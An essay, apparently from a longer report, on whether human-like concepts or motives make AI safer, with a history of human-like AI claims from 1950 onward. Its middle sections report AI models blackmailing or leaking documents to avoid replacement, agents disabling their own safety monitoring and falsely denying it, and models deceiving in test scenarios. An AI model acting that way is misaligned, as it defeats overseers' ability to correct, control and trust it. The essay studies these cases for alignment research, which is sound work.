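Human-like concepts seem to help models recognize pictures, but a more human-like model does not always do better. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (*Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, 2023) predicted that very human-like and very unhuman-like models would both learn quickly from a few examples, while those in between would do worst.

The argument models learning as a teacher describing a new object to a pupil by answering questions such as "is it more like A or more like B?" If the pupil sees the world differently from the teacher, some of the answers will mislead it. When a share ε of the answers are misleading, each answer carries 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε) bits of useful information. At ε = 0.1, the pupil needs at least 1.9 times as many answers as a perfectly matched pupil. At 0.25 it needs at least 5.3 times as many, and at 0.5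 the answers are worthless. At 0.9 the figure is 1.9 again, because a pupil that is nearly always misled can reverse every answer.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths checked the prediction on 491 vision models, using more than 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people. One test used natural photographs that people recognize but most models get wrong. The five most human-like models identified 60% of them, the five closest to average human-likeness identified 10%, and the five least human-like identified 31%. The models' ability to learn from a few examples followed a similar U shape. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that human-likeness is often sufficient but not necessary for these abilities. They add that human concepts may not help in fields such as protein folding.

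The data match the theory only loosely. In the theory, the model that learns worst is the one misled half the time, but the experiment compared the most and least human-like models with the average one. All the models in one very unhuman-like family learned well, perhaps more because of their design than because their answers were reversed. The benefits were also smaller when the test pictures showed clothes or handwritten digits instead of everyday scenes and objects.

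Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, provide stronger evidence because they made existing models more human-like. They used a task in which people see three pictures and choose the odd one out. First they adjusted one model until its choices came close to people's on pictures of 1,854 kinds of object. They then used this model to label many new sets of three pictures, and trained other models to match its similarity judgments.

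The original models were worst at broad categories. One represented lizards as close to some plants and fruits, apparently because of their colour, texture or background. After the training, it represented them as close to other animals. Muttenthaler and colleagues also collected new judgements from 473 people. On questions about broad categories, the original models chose the majority's answer 36% to 57% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. The retrained models chose it 66% to 69% of the time, more often than the average person, who agreed with the majority of the others 62% of the time.

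The retrained models also got better at ordinary tasks. They learned more from a single labelled example in 32 of 40 comparisons, and their accuracy on misleading photographs rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. Google DeepMind (2025), whose researchers led the project, announced its publication in *Nature* that November as a step towards more intuitive and trustworthy AI. The experiment supports the claim about trust only in the sense that people can rely more on such a model's visual judgements. The model has no goals, so the result cannot show how human-like concepts affect a system that has them. Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that human judgement is full of contradictions, so a perfect match with it may not be desirable.

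### Learning what people value

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) studied moral judgments, which are closer to the question of alignment. They wrote descriptions of 50 actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or paying for a cup of coffee. Some participants rated each action from 0 (very immoral) to 100 (very virtuous), and others rated how similar the actions were. The researchers also obtained a similarity matrix from each of 20 language models. The match with the human similarity ratings ranged from 0.06 to 0.40, so even the best model, GPT-4, was some way from the human pattern.

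They then gave each matrix to a simple learning program. At each of 1,000 steps, the program chose one of ten actions and received a score close to people's rating of it. The matrix let the program generalize, so after a low score for stealing the quarter, it would also predict a low score for refusing to pay a taxi driver if the two actions were similar in its matrix. The program learned on 25 of the actions, then chose among the other 25 without further feedback.

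On the unseen actions, programs with more human-like matrices did better. Representational alignment correlated at 0.63 with the average morality score and at −0.69 with the number of immoral choices. Wynn and colleagues also tried a matrix that counted two actions as similar if their descriptions were about equally long. The program using this matrix made 438 immoral choices in 1,000, compared with about 18 for a program using people's own similarity ratings.

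The results were much the same for other qualities, including honesty, fairness and loyalty. The exception was the difficulty of an action, for which more human-like programs did no better on unseen actions, perhaps because people differ so much in what they find hard. The advantage of the more human-like programs was also smaller during the learning phase, when they made slightly more immoral choices, though these were mostly borderline and they made far fewer terrible ones.

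Such a program earns points for doing what people approve of, so it already has the motive that alignment researchers are trying to produce. The experiment shows that human-like concepts make our values easier to learn, but not whether an AI that had learned those values would act on them. When Wynn and colleagues gave a version of the task directly to nine chatbots, most made less than one immoral choice on average, and the link between representational alignment and score fell to 0.1. The chatbots' earlier training had made the task too easy to reveal differences between them. All the ratings came from English-speaking internet users in the United States, so the programs learned those users' values.

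### Sharing concepts and understanding them

A machine could learn the wrong values from people even if it watched them closely. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who wants a coffee and prefers the bakery to the fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building. Alice doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows will conclude that she prefers the restaurant.

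A more careful observer considers both what Alice wants and what she knows. Suppose it starts with even odds on whether she prefers the restaurant or the bakery, and even odds on whether she knows about the shortcut to the bakery. Suppose also that Alice always goes to the place she prefers among those she thinks she can reach. After she goes to the restaurant, this observer still gives a one-in-three chance that she prefers the bakery, because she would also go to the restaurant if she preferred the bakery but did not know about the shortcut. If she later goes to a bakery on the open street, the observer will know that she prefers the bakery. The careless observer ruled out that preference after the first trip, so it has to treat the second trip as a mistake.

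Rane and colleagues built both observers as computer programs and showed them simulated routes through mazes with shortcuts. In the hardest case, the traveller did not know how to use the shortcuts and could reach the preferred goal in only one maze out of three. The careless program confidently named the wrong goal, while the careful one got it right. When 100 people watched the same routes, they reached conclusions much closer to the careful program's.

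The study's title calls aligning concepts a prerequisite for aligning values, but the careful program did not share Alice's concepts. It had a correct map of the maze and a separate model of her incorrect one. It needed to understand how she saw things, and an AI with very strange concepts of its own might also be able to do that.

In the later position paper *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) defend the stronger claim that AI systems should understand the world through the same concepts as people. They give the example of a young child who thinks a tall glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. An adult and this child would find it hard to agree on a fair share. But the adult still knows exactly how the child sees the glasses, and whether the adult satisfies the child, measures the juice or cheats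 depends on the adult's motives. Rane and colleagues also accept that matching representations does not guarantee that a model uses human concepts in a human way.

Together, these experiments support Carlsmith's narrow requirement that an AI understand concepts such as honesty and manipulation well enough to apply them as we would. They do not test the broader claim that an AI must also have human-like drives.

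### Stories about good and bad machines

Because human writing contains few characters who willingly accept correction, developers may have to write some. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether this works. They trained language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), varying only the text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs in these documents behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

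The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the assistant's own values. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios but not the other 1,503, so the researchers could see whether any effect would spread.

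| Text about AI | Misaligned choices, covered scenarios | Misaligned choices, held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples did far more than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained without stories about AI has never seen an AI consider a harmful option and reject it. The evidence that bad stories do harm is weaker. They had no effect on the held-out scenarios, and the rise from 45% to 51% could partly reflect the model being less sure what it is reading, since random choice would give 50%.

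Post-training reduced these differences but did not remove them. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on bad examples ended up somewhat better than the ordinary one, possibly because it is easier to train a model out of behaviour it can clearly represent. Adding the good examples only in the last 1% of training worked nearly as well as using them throughout. Scores on tests of general ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points.

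Tice and colleagues tested only small models choosing between two written options, and did not repeat the training from different random starting points. The good examples also failed to protect the models against emergent misalignment. But the results do bear on the dispute about human-likeness. The models learned their conduct from text, as the persona theory predicts, and they improved by reading about an AI that does not behave like most people, few of whom would design a successor to carry out someone else's values in place of their own. In this case, at least, developers improved the models' choices by giving them a better character to copy, though it was not a more human one.

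### Training a model to represent others as itself

The closest thing to an experiment on human-like drives comes from AE Studio, an American company. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) tried to produce in language models something similar to an overlap seen in human brains. Neuroscientists have found that when someone sees another person in distress, part of the brain responds somewhat as it does to their own distress. The overlap is greater in people who have done extremely altruistic things and smaller in people with psychopathic traits.

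In the main test, the model is in a house with a burglar called Bob. One room contains something expensive that both want to steal, and Bob asks where it is. The researchers count it as deception if the model sends him to the wrong room. To train the models, they used pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the model or Bob was stealing and receiving advice. They recorded the network's activity for both sentences and adjusted the network to make the two patterns more alike.

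After the training, the share of deceptive answers fell from 74% to 17% in a small model, Mistral 7B, and from 100% to 9% and 3% in two larger ones. Asking the models to be honest had almost no effect. The trained models could still tell themselves from Bob. When they and Bob had seen an object in different places, all three could nearly always say where Bob thought it was. The larger models also became honest in two new stories, about a treasure hunt and an escape room. Mistral still deceived almost every time in the treasure hunt and more than half the time in the escape room.

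This may not be empathy. A model advising itself would name the room with the expensive object, so if its internal state for Bob becomes more like its state for itself, it will name that room for Bob too. A decent person in the house would not help the burglar. For one of the larger models, the researchers' first measure of overlap across the network did not change, and they found an increase only when they measured a different set of components. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) criticizes the method as driven mainly by intuition and notes that it depends on finding the right representations of self and other inside the network.

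Carauleanu and colleagues also trained simple software agents in a small virtual space where one agent benefited from leading another into a trap. Agents with no reason to deceive showed more overlap than deceptive ones, and training for overlap made a deceptive agent behave much like an honest one. This suggests that overlap might help researchers detect deception as well as reduce it. They have not tested the method on a model that tries to hide its intentions over a long period, which is the case that matters most for Hinton's proposal.

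### Human, alien or neither

In several simulations, AI models have failed in ways that resemble human misconduct, which is evidence against the claim that human-likeness reliably makes AI safer. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models from several developers the role of an assistant in an invented company. The models then learned that the company planned to replace them, or that its aims now conflicted with the goal it had given them. Models from every developer at least sometimes blackmailed someone or leaked confidential documents.

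An employee who feared dismissal might do the same, and many thrillers have such plots. The persona theory would explain the results as the Assistant taking a role familiar from human stories. But the researchers designed the scenarios so that misconduct was nearly the only way for a model to protect its position or its goal. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often models would behave like this in ordinary work.

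Other behaviors seem human at first but less so on closer inspection. According to *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models, like people, tend to associate themselves with good things more than they do their rivals. Unlike a person's self-preference, however, a model's can be weakened by telling it that it is one of its rivals, because the preference depends on which model it believes it is.

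AI agents also misbehaved outside simulations in 2026. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents (Fortune, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). In June, one of its agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal. Later in October, the company described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said that this might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

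Over-persistence is somewhat human-like. A keen contractor might also go beyond an instruction to please a client or finish early, but there is no sign that these agents wanted either. A simpler explanation is that training rewards finished tasks, which teaches an agent to get past obstacles. The false denial looks more human, since a guilty person might lie, but the agent may also have been mistaken about what it had done.

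A model can reason strangely while pursuing an ordinary goal. In a talk in December 2025, Joe Carlsmith showed a passage from OpenAI's research in which a model considered whether to cheat. Its private reasoning mentioned "watchers" and kept returning to the phrase "they parted illusions", which has no obvious meaning. Carlsmith was unsure how to interpret the passage, but he thought it was reasonable to see it as a sign of an alien mind that might betray us. The passage is good evidence that the model thinks in an unhuman way, but poor evidence that its motives are unhuman, because wanting to get away with cheating is a familiar human motive.

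Carlsmith also repeated his essay's observation that no AI had yet gone rogue for a strange goal. He said a case might turn up within six months, and that he would change his mind if it did. The scheming he knew of was close to cheating for reward, or to valuing survival for its own sake. He complained that some people treat each bizarre episode as evidence of alien motives but learn nothing from the many models that behave well.

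A year later, the published descriptions of the Medicare breach and the monitoring cases do not refute him. They concern agents that overstepped while doing assigned work, and none mentions a strange final goal. These agents are also more capable than those of 2025, which gives the continued absence of such a case more weight. But OpenAI has not explained why the agents in the monitoring cases acted as they did, which limits how much those cases can support his remark.

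Two further problems call for caution. Models state their reasons in language they learned from people, so the reasons are likely to sound human whatever caused the behaviour. A reader of Carlsmith's essay also objected that good behaviour so far proves little if a model is only waiting until it can escape control. When an audience member asked how researchers could trust that findings from models that do not scheme also hold for models that do, Carlsmith replied that they cannot. He thinks researchers must first rule out scheming some other way.

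### An experiment that would separate the positions

To find out whether human-like motives make an AI safer, researchers would have to vary the motives while keeping everything else as equal as possible. Using the method of Tice and colleagues, a team could train several models on the same text plus one of two sets of stories about the Assistant. In one set, the Assistant would love the people it works for, take pride in its honesty and feel hurt when they distrust it. In the other, it would have none of these feelings and would simply follow instructions and reject rogue actions. Half the models trained on each set would also be trained to bring their concepts closer to people's, as Muttenthaler and colleagues did with vision models.

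The team would first check that the stories had produced the intended difference, using the models' internal activity as well as their answers. It would then keep only models that behaved equally well in familiar situations, and compare them in unfamiliar ones where they could gain by disobeying. The tests should include hard cases of manipulation, attempts to change the models' values, and replacement by a copy. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) includes a version of the replacement test, in which researchers ask five models whether they would approve of an identical deployment taking their place. A character with a human fear of death might object, while a good instruction-follower should not.

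Hinton and Byrnes should expect the loving models to keep behaving well in situations where the instruction-followers find loopholes. Carlsmith should expect instruction-followers with human-like concepts to do at least as well as the loving models and to accept shutdown more readily. He should expect those with stranger concepts to fail on manipulation. If Marks and colleagues are right, the instruction-followers may be hard to make, because the network might treat the Assistant's coldness as a sign of hidden resentment, and other human traits would come with it.

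Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 hours on a powerful AI chip for each model. Three copies of each of the four kinds would take about 240,000 hours, which a large laboratory could manage. Models of that size are too weak to act as agents, so the team would need to repeat the experiment with larger ones and see how the difference between the two characters changed. If the loving models' lead grew with ability, that would be the first direct evidence for the argument from drives. If both kinds behaved worse as they became more capable, that would be evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's view. Yudkowsky and Soares could also object to a good result, because no safe test can include a real opportunity to take over the world.

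## Claims of human-like machines, 1950 to 1990

The sceptic's second premise is that claims of human-like AI have always failed. The best-known claims date from the field's first forty years, and they differ more than the premise suggests. Some forecasts came true decades late, while others failed because the approach behind them could never do what its inventors expected. Hardly any concerned motives, the subject of the argument's first premise.

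### Turing's imitation game

The British mathematician Alan Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to discuss. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he replaced it with a game. An interrogator asks typed questions of a man and a woman, who are out of sight, and tries to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Copeland (2004) notes in *The Essential Turing* that Turing had described a restricted version of the game in an earlier paper.

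Turing's imitation game tests human-like behaviour, including human weaknesses. In one of his sample exchanges, the player takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 to 70,764 and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing expected a machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because accuracy would give it away. He also accepted that a machine might think in a way quite unlike ours and so play badly, which means that failing the game would not show that a machine could not think. This did not trouble him, because he cared only about whether some machine could play well.

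The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing answered that nobody can directly observe another person's feelings either. Oral examiners take good answers as a sign that a student understands, and Turing thought Jefferson would accept the same evidence from a machine that could defend its sonnet line by line. He did not claim that such a machine would feel anything. He agreed that consciousness is mysterious, but did not think the mystery had to be solved before discussing the imitation game.

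In 1950, Turing forecast that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning. He measured capacity as the base-two logarithm of the number of states a machine can be in, so 10⁹ is a billion bits, or about 125 megabytes. That was about 6,000 times the capacity of the computer then working at Manchester. Ordinary home computers had more storage than this by 2000, but the chatbots that competed for prizes in the 1990s did not come close to deceiving people 30% of the time. Later programs have reached that rate, so the forecast came true late.

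### What the perceptron computed

In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, of the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, introduced the *perceptron*, an early neural network that sorted images into classes. Rosenblatt (1958) described it as a machine that "senses, recognizes, remembers, and responds like the human mind." He modelled its organization on the brain's, so he was claiming that it resembled humans in mechanism as well as behaviour.

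The simplest version has a grid of light sensors and two groups of "association units", each wired to sensors at random. One group stands for the answer 1 and the other for the answer 0. The machine adds up the signals from each group and gives the answer with the larger total. A unit's signal grows stronger whenever the unit is active, and a feedback signal speeds up this growth in the winning group. To teach the machine, an experimenter shows it squares while forcing the answer 1, then circles while forcing the answer 0. A new square tends to activate many of the units that earlier squares strengthened, so the machine usually answers 1.

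Rosenblatt calculated that a perceptron with 100 units in each group, after seeing 100 squares and 100 circles, would be right 92% of the time on shapes it had seen and 85% of the time on new ones. With unlimited training, both figures would settle at 88.7%. A simulation on an IBM 704 computer supported the main predictions.

Rosenblatt also made a bolder claim. This kind of perceptron, left alone, ended up giving the same answer to everything, but he had a theorem that if the strength of each unit faded over time, the machine would sort its surroundings into meaningful classes with no human help, and that these classes would bear some relation to the human idea of similarity. This is an early claim of human-like concepts. Simulations of the fading version were still under way when he wrote. The Navy, which was paying for the work, was less careful. The Office of Naval Research's *Digital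 Computer Newsletter* announced in July 1958 that Rosenblatt had "successfully demonstrated and proven" the concept of a machine that recognizes its surroundings without training, although the machine was about a year from completion.

The most notorious claim appeared in the *New York Times*, which, according to The Conversation, cited the Navy as saying that the perceptron would lead to machines able to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce themselves and be "conscious of its existence." Historians often blame Rosenblatt for the hype, and Olazaran (1993) reports the common charge that he exaggerated and so provoked his critics. Rosenblatt's own article gives grounds for the charge, but it does not predict consciousness, and it warns against expecting practical uses soon. In an exchange included in *Perceptron* (Dobson and Mosteirin, punctum books, 2025), Rosenblatt is asked what the machine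 could not do and answers, "Love. Hope. Despair. Human nature, in short."

Rosenblatt's machine, the Mark I, had 400 light sensors, according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*. Its limits were partly mathematical. For example, a device with two sensors might add a weight *a* if the first is lit and *b* if the second is lit, and answer yes if the total exceeds a threshold *t*. No choice of *a*, *b* and *t* makes it answer yes when exactly one sensor is lit and no otherwise.

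- With only the first lit, *a* > *t*, and with only the second lit, *b* > *t*. So *a* + *b* > 2*t*.
- With neither lit, the total is 0 and the answer must be no, so *t* is at least 0.
- It follows that *a* + *b* > *t*, and the device wrongly answers yes when both are lit.

No choice of weights avoids this. Rosenblatt's association units could each take input from several sensors, which solves the problem for two sensors. But in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a perceptron cannot compute whether the number of lit sensors is odd unless at least one unit takes input from every sensor.

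The remedy was a second layer whose connections also learn. Researchers lacked a good way to train one until the mid-1980s, when they found how to pass errors back through the network (IISc, *The Perceptron*, 2026). Rosenblatt, who died in 1971, had predicted that perceptrons would one day read print and handwriting, respond to spoken commands and help translate speech between languages. These practical forecasts came true decades later, in far larger networks descended from his, but nobody has shown that any of these networks is conscious.

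### The General Problem Solver and Simon's forecasts

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, a political scientist and economist, made the most direct claim that a program thought as people do. From 1955 onward, Newell aimed to understand the human mind through computer simulation, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (1997). Newell and Simon worked with the programmer Cliff Shaw to write the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems, and then the General Problem Solver.

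The program compared its current state with its goal, found the most important difference, and looked for an action that would reduce it. If it could not yet take that action, it made removing the obstacle a new goal. Someone who wants a piano in an upstairs flat reasons in the same way. The piano has to be raised, a hoist can raise it, and the hoist needs a beam to hang from, so the next job is to find a beam. The chapter "Allen Newell" in *This Could Be Important* calls this procedure means-ends analysis and describes it as one of several rules of thumb that the two men took from human problem solving.

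Newell and Simon tested the General Problem Solver as a psychological theory. They recorded people thinking aloud as they solved logic problems, then compared their steps with the program's. The steps matched well in places, and the work lasted as an account of how people solve puzzles. Their 1972 book *Human Problem Solving* greatly influenced cognitive psychology. But the program was less general than its name suggested, because it could work only on problems that a person had already described as a starting point, a goal and a list of permitted moves. Unlike logic exercises, most problems people face do not have that form. Newell spent much of the rest of his career working on the inflexibility that kept such programs from becoming a complete theory of mind.

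In a 1957 address to operations researchers, published with Newell in 1958, Simon said that machines now existed "that think, that learn and that create." His evidence included a computer that designed small electric motors, one that played a fair game of checkers, and one at the University of Illinois that composed music. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, the mathematician Richard Bellman objected that it was "irresponsible" to use such words without carefully saying what they meant.

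Simon then made four predictions for the next ten years. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020) quotes two of them, that a computer would be the world's chess champion and that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. He also predicted that a computer would write music that critics thought had real aesthetic value, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

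None of the four forecasts had clearly come true by the end of 1967. The chess forecast came true in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. That October, Crocker (1997) disputed this in a mailing-list post, *Re: Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, arguing that IBM had tuned the machine to beat Kasparov and that it would probably have failed in the preliminary rounds of a real championship. Later programs removed any doubt. The forecast about theorems also came true late. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, and AI systems have since proved much more important results. The music forecast is harder to date because it depends on which critics one asks.

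The prediction about psychology failed, because only a minority of psychologists write their theories as programs. It was also the only one of the four that depended on machines thinking as people do. The other three required only human-level results, which a machine could reach in other ways, as happened in chess. Newell, Shaw and Simon had written a chess program that considered a few promising moves, as a person does, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, a column by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, concludes that computers mastered chess only with techniques that had no plausible connection to human cognition.

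Simon stood by his predictions. When the philosopher William Rapaport asked him for a reference in September 1998, he replied that they were "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and that he would make them again for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon exchanged the emails under the subject *citation needed for your prediction about chess*). He was arguably right about the direction of progress, at least for chess and theorems, but his date for chess was about thirty years too early.

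Simon later made a much broader forecast in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), writing that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. In 1985 no machine could clean a house or hold an ordinary conversation. Minsky similarly claimed that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist by the mid-to-late 1970s. Both claims were about human-level ability in everything, and neither was based on a particular system.

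The field's textbooks reflected the disappointment. Haigh points out that a widely used 1963 anthology opened with Turing's paper. Two later definitions of AI did not require a machine to resemble a person. Patrick Winston's 1977 textbook gave the goals of AI as making computers more useful and understanding the principles that make intelligence possible. In 1983 Elaine Rich defined AI as getting computers to do things that people, for the moment, do better.

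### ELIZA's keyword rules

ELIZA, a program by Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), let people hold a typed conversation with a computer. Weizenbaum claimed almost nothing for it, though others made large claims. In *ELIZA* (1966), he wrote that he wanted to explain the program so plainly that its magic would crumble away, and according to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), he did not intend it as a chatbot.

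The program looks for keywords, such as "you". One of the rules for "you" applies to any sentence where "me" appears later. Given "It seems that you hate me", this rule splits the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". A second rule keeps only "hate" and puts it between "What makes you think I" and "you", which gives "What makes you think I hate you". The program would treat any other word in place of "hate" the same way.

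Some keywords outrank others. In "I know everybody laughed at me", "everybody" outranks "I" because people who say "everybody" usually have someone particular in mind. The program then asks who that is. "Computer" has the highest rank in the published script, 50, and prompts questions such as whether computers worry the user. If a sentence contains no keyword, the program uses a stock phrase such as "Please go on".

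ELIZA could also return to an earlier remark, which produced the most impressive moment in Weizenbaum's sample conversation. A woman says early on that her boyfriend made her come there. Much later she types only "Bullies", and the program's reply is a question about whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come. The program produces this apparent insight by storing some phrases that begin with "my", one of which it can bring back with a stock opening when it finds no keyword.

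Weizenbaum had ELIZA imitate a psychotherapist because patients assume that a therapist's questions have a purpose. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient doesn't conclude that the therapist knows nothing about boats. ELIZA's users likewise supplied the understanding that the program lacked. Weizenbaum wrote that a principal objective of ELIZA had so far been to conceal its lack of understanding. He thought the real test of understanding was whether a listener can draw valid conclusions from what it hears, and ELIZA discarded nearly everything it was told.

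Even so, Weizenbaum reported that some users were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. His secretary knew it was a program because she had watched him write it, but after typing a few sentences to it she asked him to leave the room. Others thought ELIZA had solved the problem of understanding language, and therapists proposed automated treatment, according to the University of St Andrews' *Joseph Weizenbaum*. The tendency to see understanding in a program's output later became known as the ELIZA effect.

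The evidence for these reactions is thinner than their fame suggests. Weizenbaum did not report how many users took the program for a person. In Eliza Archaeology's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024), David Berry compares drafts of the sample conversation from the MIT archives and finds that Weizenbaum tidied it before publication. The woman hopes to get along with her father in a March 1965 version, but with her mother in the published one. Berry thinks Weizenbaum probably combined several conversations. There is less doubt about the program itself, because Lane, Hay and colleagues found an original printout of much of the code and ran it on a restored copy of the 1960s operating system (*ELIZA Reanimated*, 2025).

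ELIZA belongs in the record mainly because its audience made false claims about it. A sceptic who counts it among AI researchers' failures has to ignore what its author wrote.

### SHRDLU and its world of blocks

SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT between 1968 and 1970, did far better by Weizenbaum's own test. It conversed in typed English about coloured blocks, pyramids and a box on a simulated table, and it could move these objects with a simulated arm. It kept a complete record of where everything was, worked out the grammar of each sentence, and turned requests into plans.

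If a user asked SHRDLU to put a green pyramid on a red cube that already had something on top, it would find the cube, move the obstacle to an empty space and then place the pyramid. Because it recorded its goals, it could explain its actions afterwards. Asked why it had moved the obstacle, it would answer that it was clearing the cube, and further questions would lead back to the user's request. If a user told it to grasp "the pyramid" when there were several, it would ask which one. It could also learn a new word from a definition and build an example.

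Winograd claimed that the program understood language within its small world. It did, in the sense that it drew correct conclusions and acted on them. Observers hoped that the same methods would extend to larger worlds, but they did not. Winograd himself gave an example of the difficulty. In the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", the word "they" means the councilmen. With "advocated" in place of "feared", it means the demonstrators. No rule of grammar decides this. A reader has to know something about councils, protests and violence, and there is no complete list of such facts, whereas there was one for the blocks.

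Winograd later gave up the approach. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), he and Fernando Flores argued that computers programmed this way could not understand language as people do.

### Expert systems and Cyc

Some researchers responded by choosing subjects that required only a limited number of facts. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and others developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, was an *expert system*, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists. It recommended treatment for serious infections. Under one of its rules, a certain stain, shape and pattern of growth counted as evidence of strength 0.7 that a bacterium was *Staphylococcus*. If a second rule supported the same conclusion, the program multiplied that rule's strength by the difference between 1 and the first strength, then added the result to the first. Evidence of 0.7 and 0.4 therefore combined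 to give 0.7 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.7), or 0.82.

In an evaluation published in 1979, outside specialists judged MYCIN's treatments acceptable in 65% of their ratings, against 62.5% for the best-rated of the Stanford faculty members also evaluated. The program performed at about human level on one difficult task, but it was human-like only in that its rules came from doctors, and it had no concept of a patient. Companies built many such systems in the 1980s, and some saved their owners a good deal of money. But the systems failed in unfamiliar situations, as The Conversation explains, and enthusiasm collapsed around 1987.

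Douglas Lenat, who had worked on AI at Stanford, thought that AI programs lacked common sense. He liked to point out that a program for diagnosing skin diseases, if given a description of a rusty old car, might conclude that the car had measles. A person would know that cars do not catch diseases. In 1984 Lenat began Cyc at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, to write down the common sense that people take for granted. Its staff entered facts and rules in a logical language, such as that a person who has died stays dead, or that nobody can be in two places at once. Other programs would draw on this store when their own rules did not cover a case, and Lenat expected that after about a decade Cyc would know enough to learn the rest by reading.

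Lenat's claim for Cyc was about human-like knowledge, and so about concepts more than behaviour. He was also more patient than those who made the other early claims, and said openly that success would take many years of dull work. By 1990 Cyc had not reached the point where he expected it to start learning by itself, and it never reached it in the way he had hoped, even after its staff had entered millions of statements. Haigh judges that Cyc served mostly to show the limits of AI based on explicit symbols and rules. Defenders could answer that it found commercial customers, and that Lenat was right about the problem even if his solution failed. Programs did need an enormous amount of everyday knowledge, and language models later acquired much of it from text, without hand-written rules. Lenat worked on Cyc until he died in 2023.

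## Claims of human-like machines since 2014

Claims made since 2014 are easier to check than Simon's forecasts because most came with a test of an existing machine. Several have also proved more accurate. The most famous claim, that a machine could pass for a person in conversation, failed in 2014 but held up about a decade later.

### Eugene Goostman

On 7 June 2014, the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death, the University of Reading held a contest at the Royal Society in London in which judges had typed conversations with people and with five programs. One program, Eugene Goostman, posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa and fooled 10 of the 30 judges, according to Communications of the ACM. The university announced in *First Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) that a computer had passed the Turing test for the first time. To pass, a program had to fool judges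 more than 30% of the time in five-minute conversations, so Eugene would have failed if it had fooled one fewer judge.

The pass mark came from Turing's forecast for the year 2000, which he did not intend as the standard for passing. A blog post published that week, *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014), pointed out that a machine passes only if judges do no better than chance, and these judges had identified Eugene correctly almost 70% of the time. The judges also had very little evidence. One judge, the computer scientist Luke Hunsberger, said the five minutes covered two conversations at once, and estimated that a judge might manage four or five exchanges in each.

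Eugene's character also lowered the judges' expectations. Its creator, Vladimir Veselov, said that a 13-year-old boy could plausibly claim to know anything and still not know everything. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked the program whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger, it said it could not choose right now. It told him that a camel had between two and four legs, perhaps three, and gave the same answer for an ant. In his blog post, Aaronson recalled a joke by John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", about an earlier program that imitated a paranoid patient. McCarthy said he could use an electric typewriter to imitate a child who never spoke, because it would just sit there and hum.

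Eugene did reach the rate that Turing had forecast, 14 years late. The claim that it passed his test was wrong.

### Language models in the Turing test

The first language models given the Turing test did not do much better. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), ELIZA, a program that follows keyword rules, fooled more people than GPT-3.5 and several versions of GPT-4. In *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025), GPT-4-Turbo failed a three-player version of the test with no time limit.

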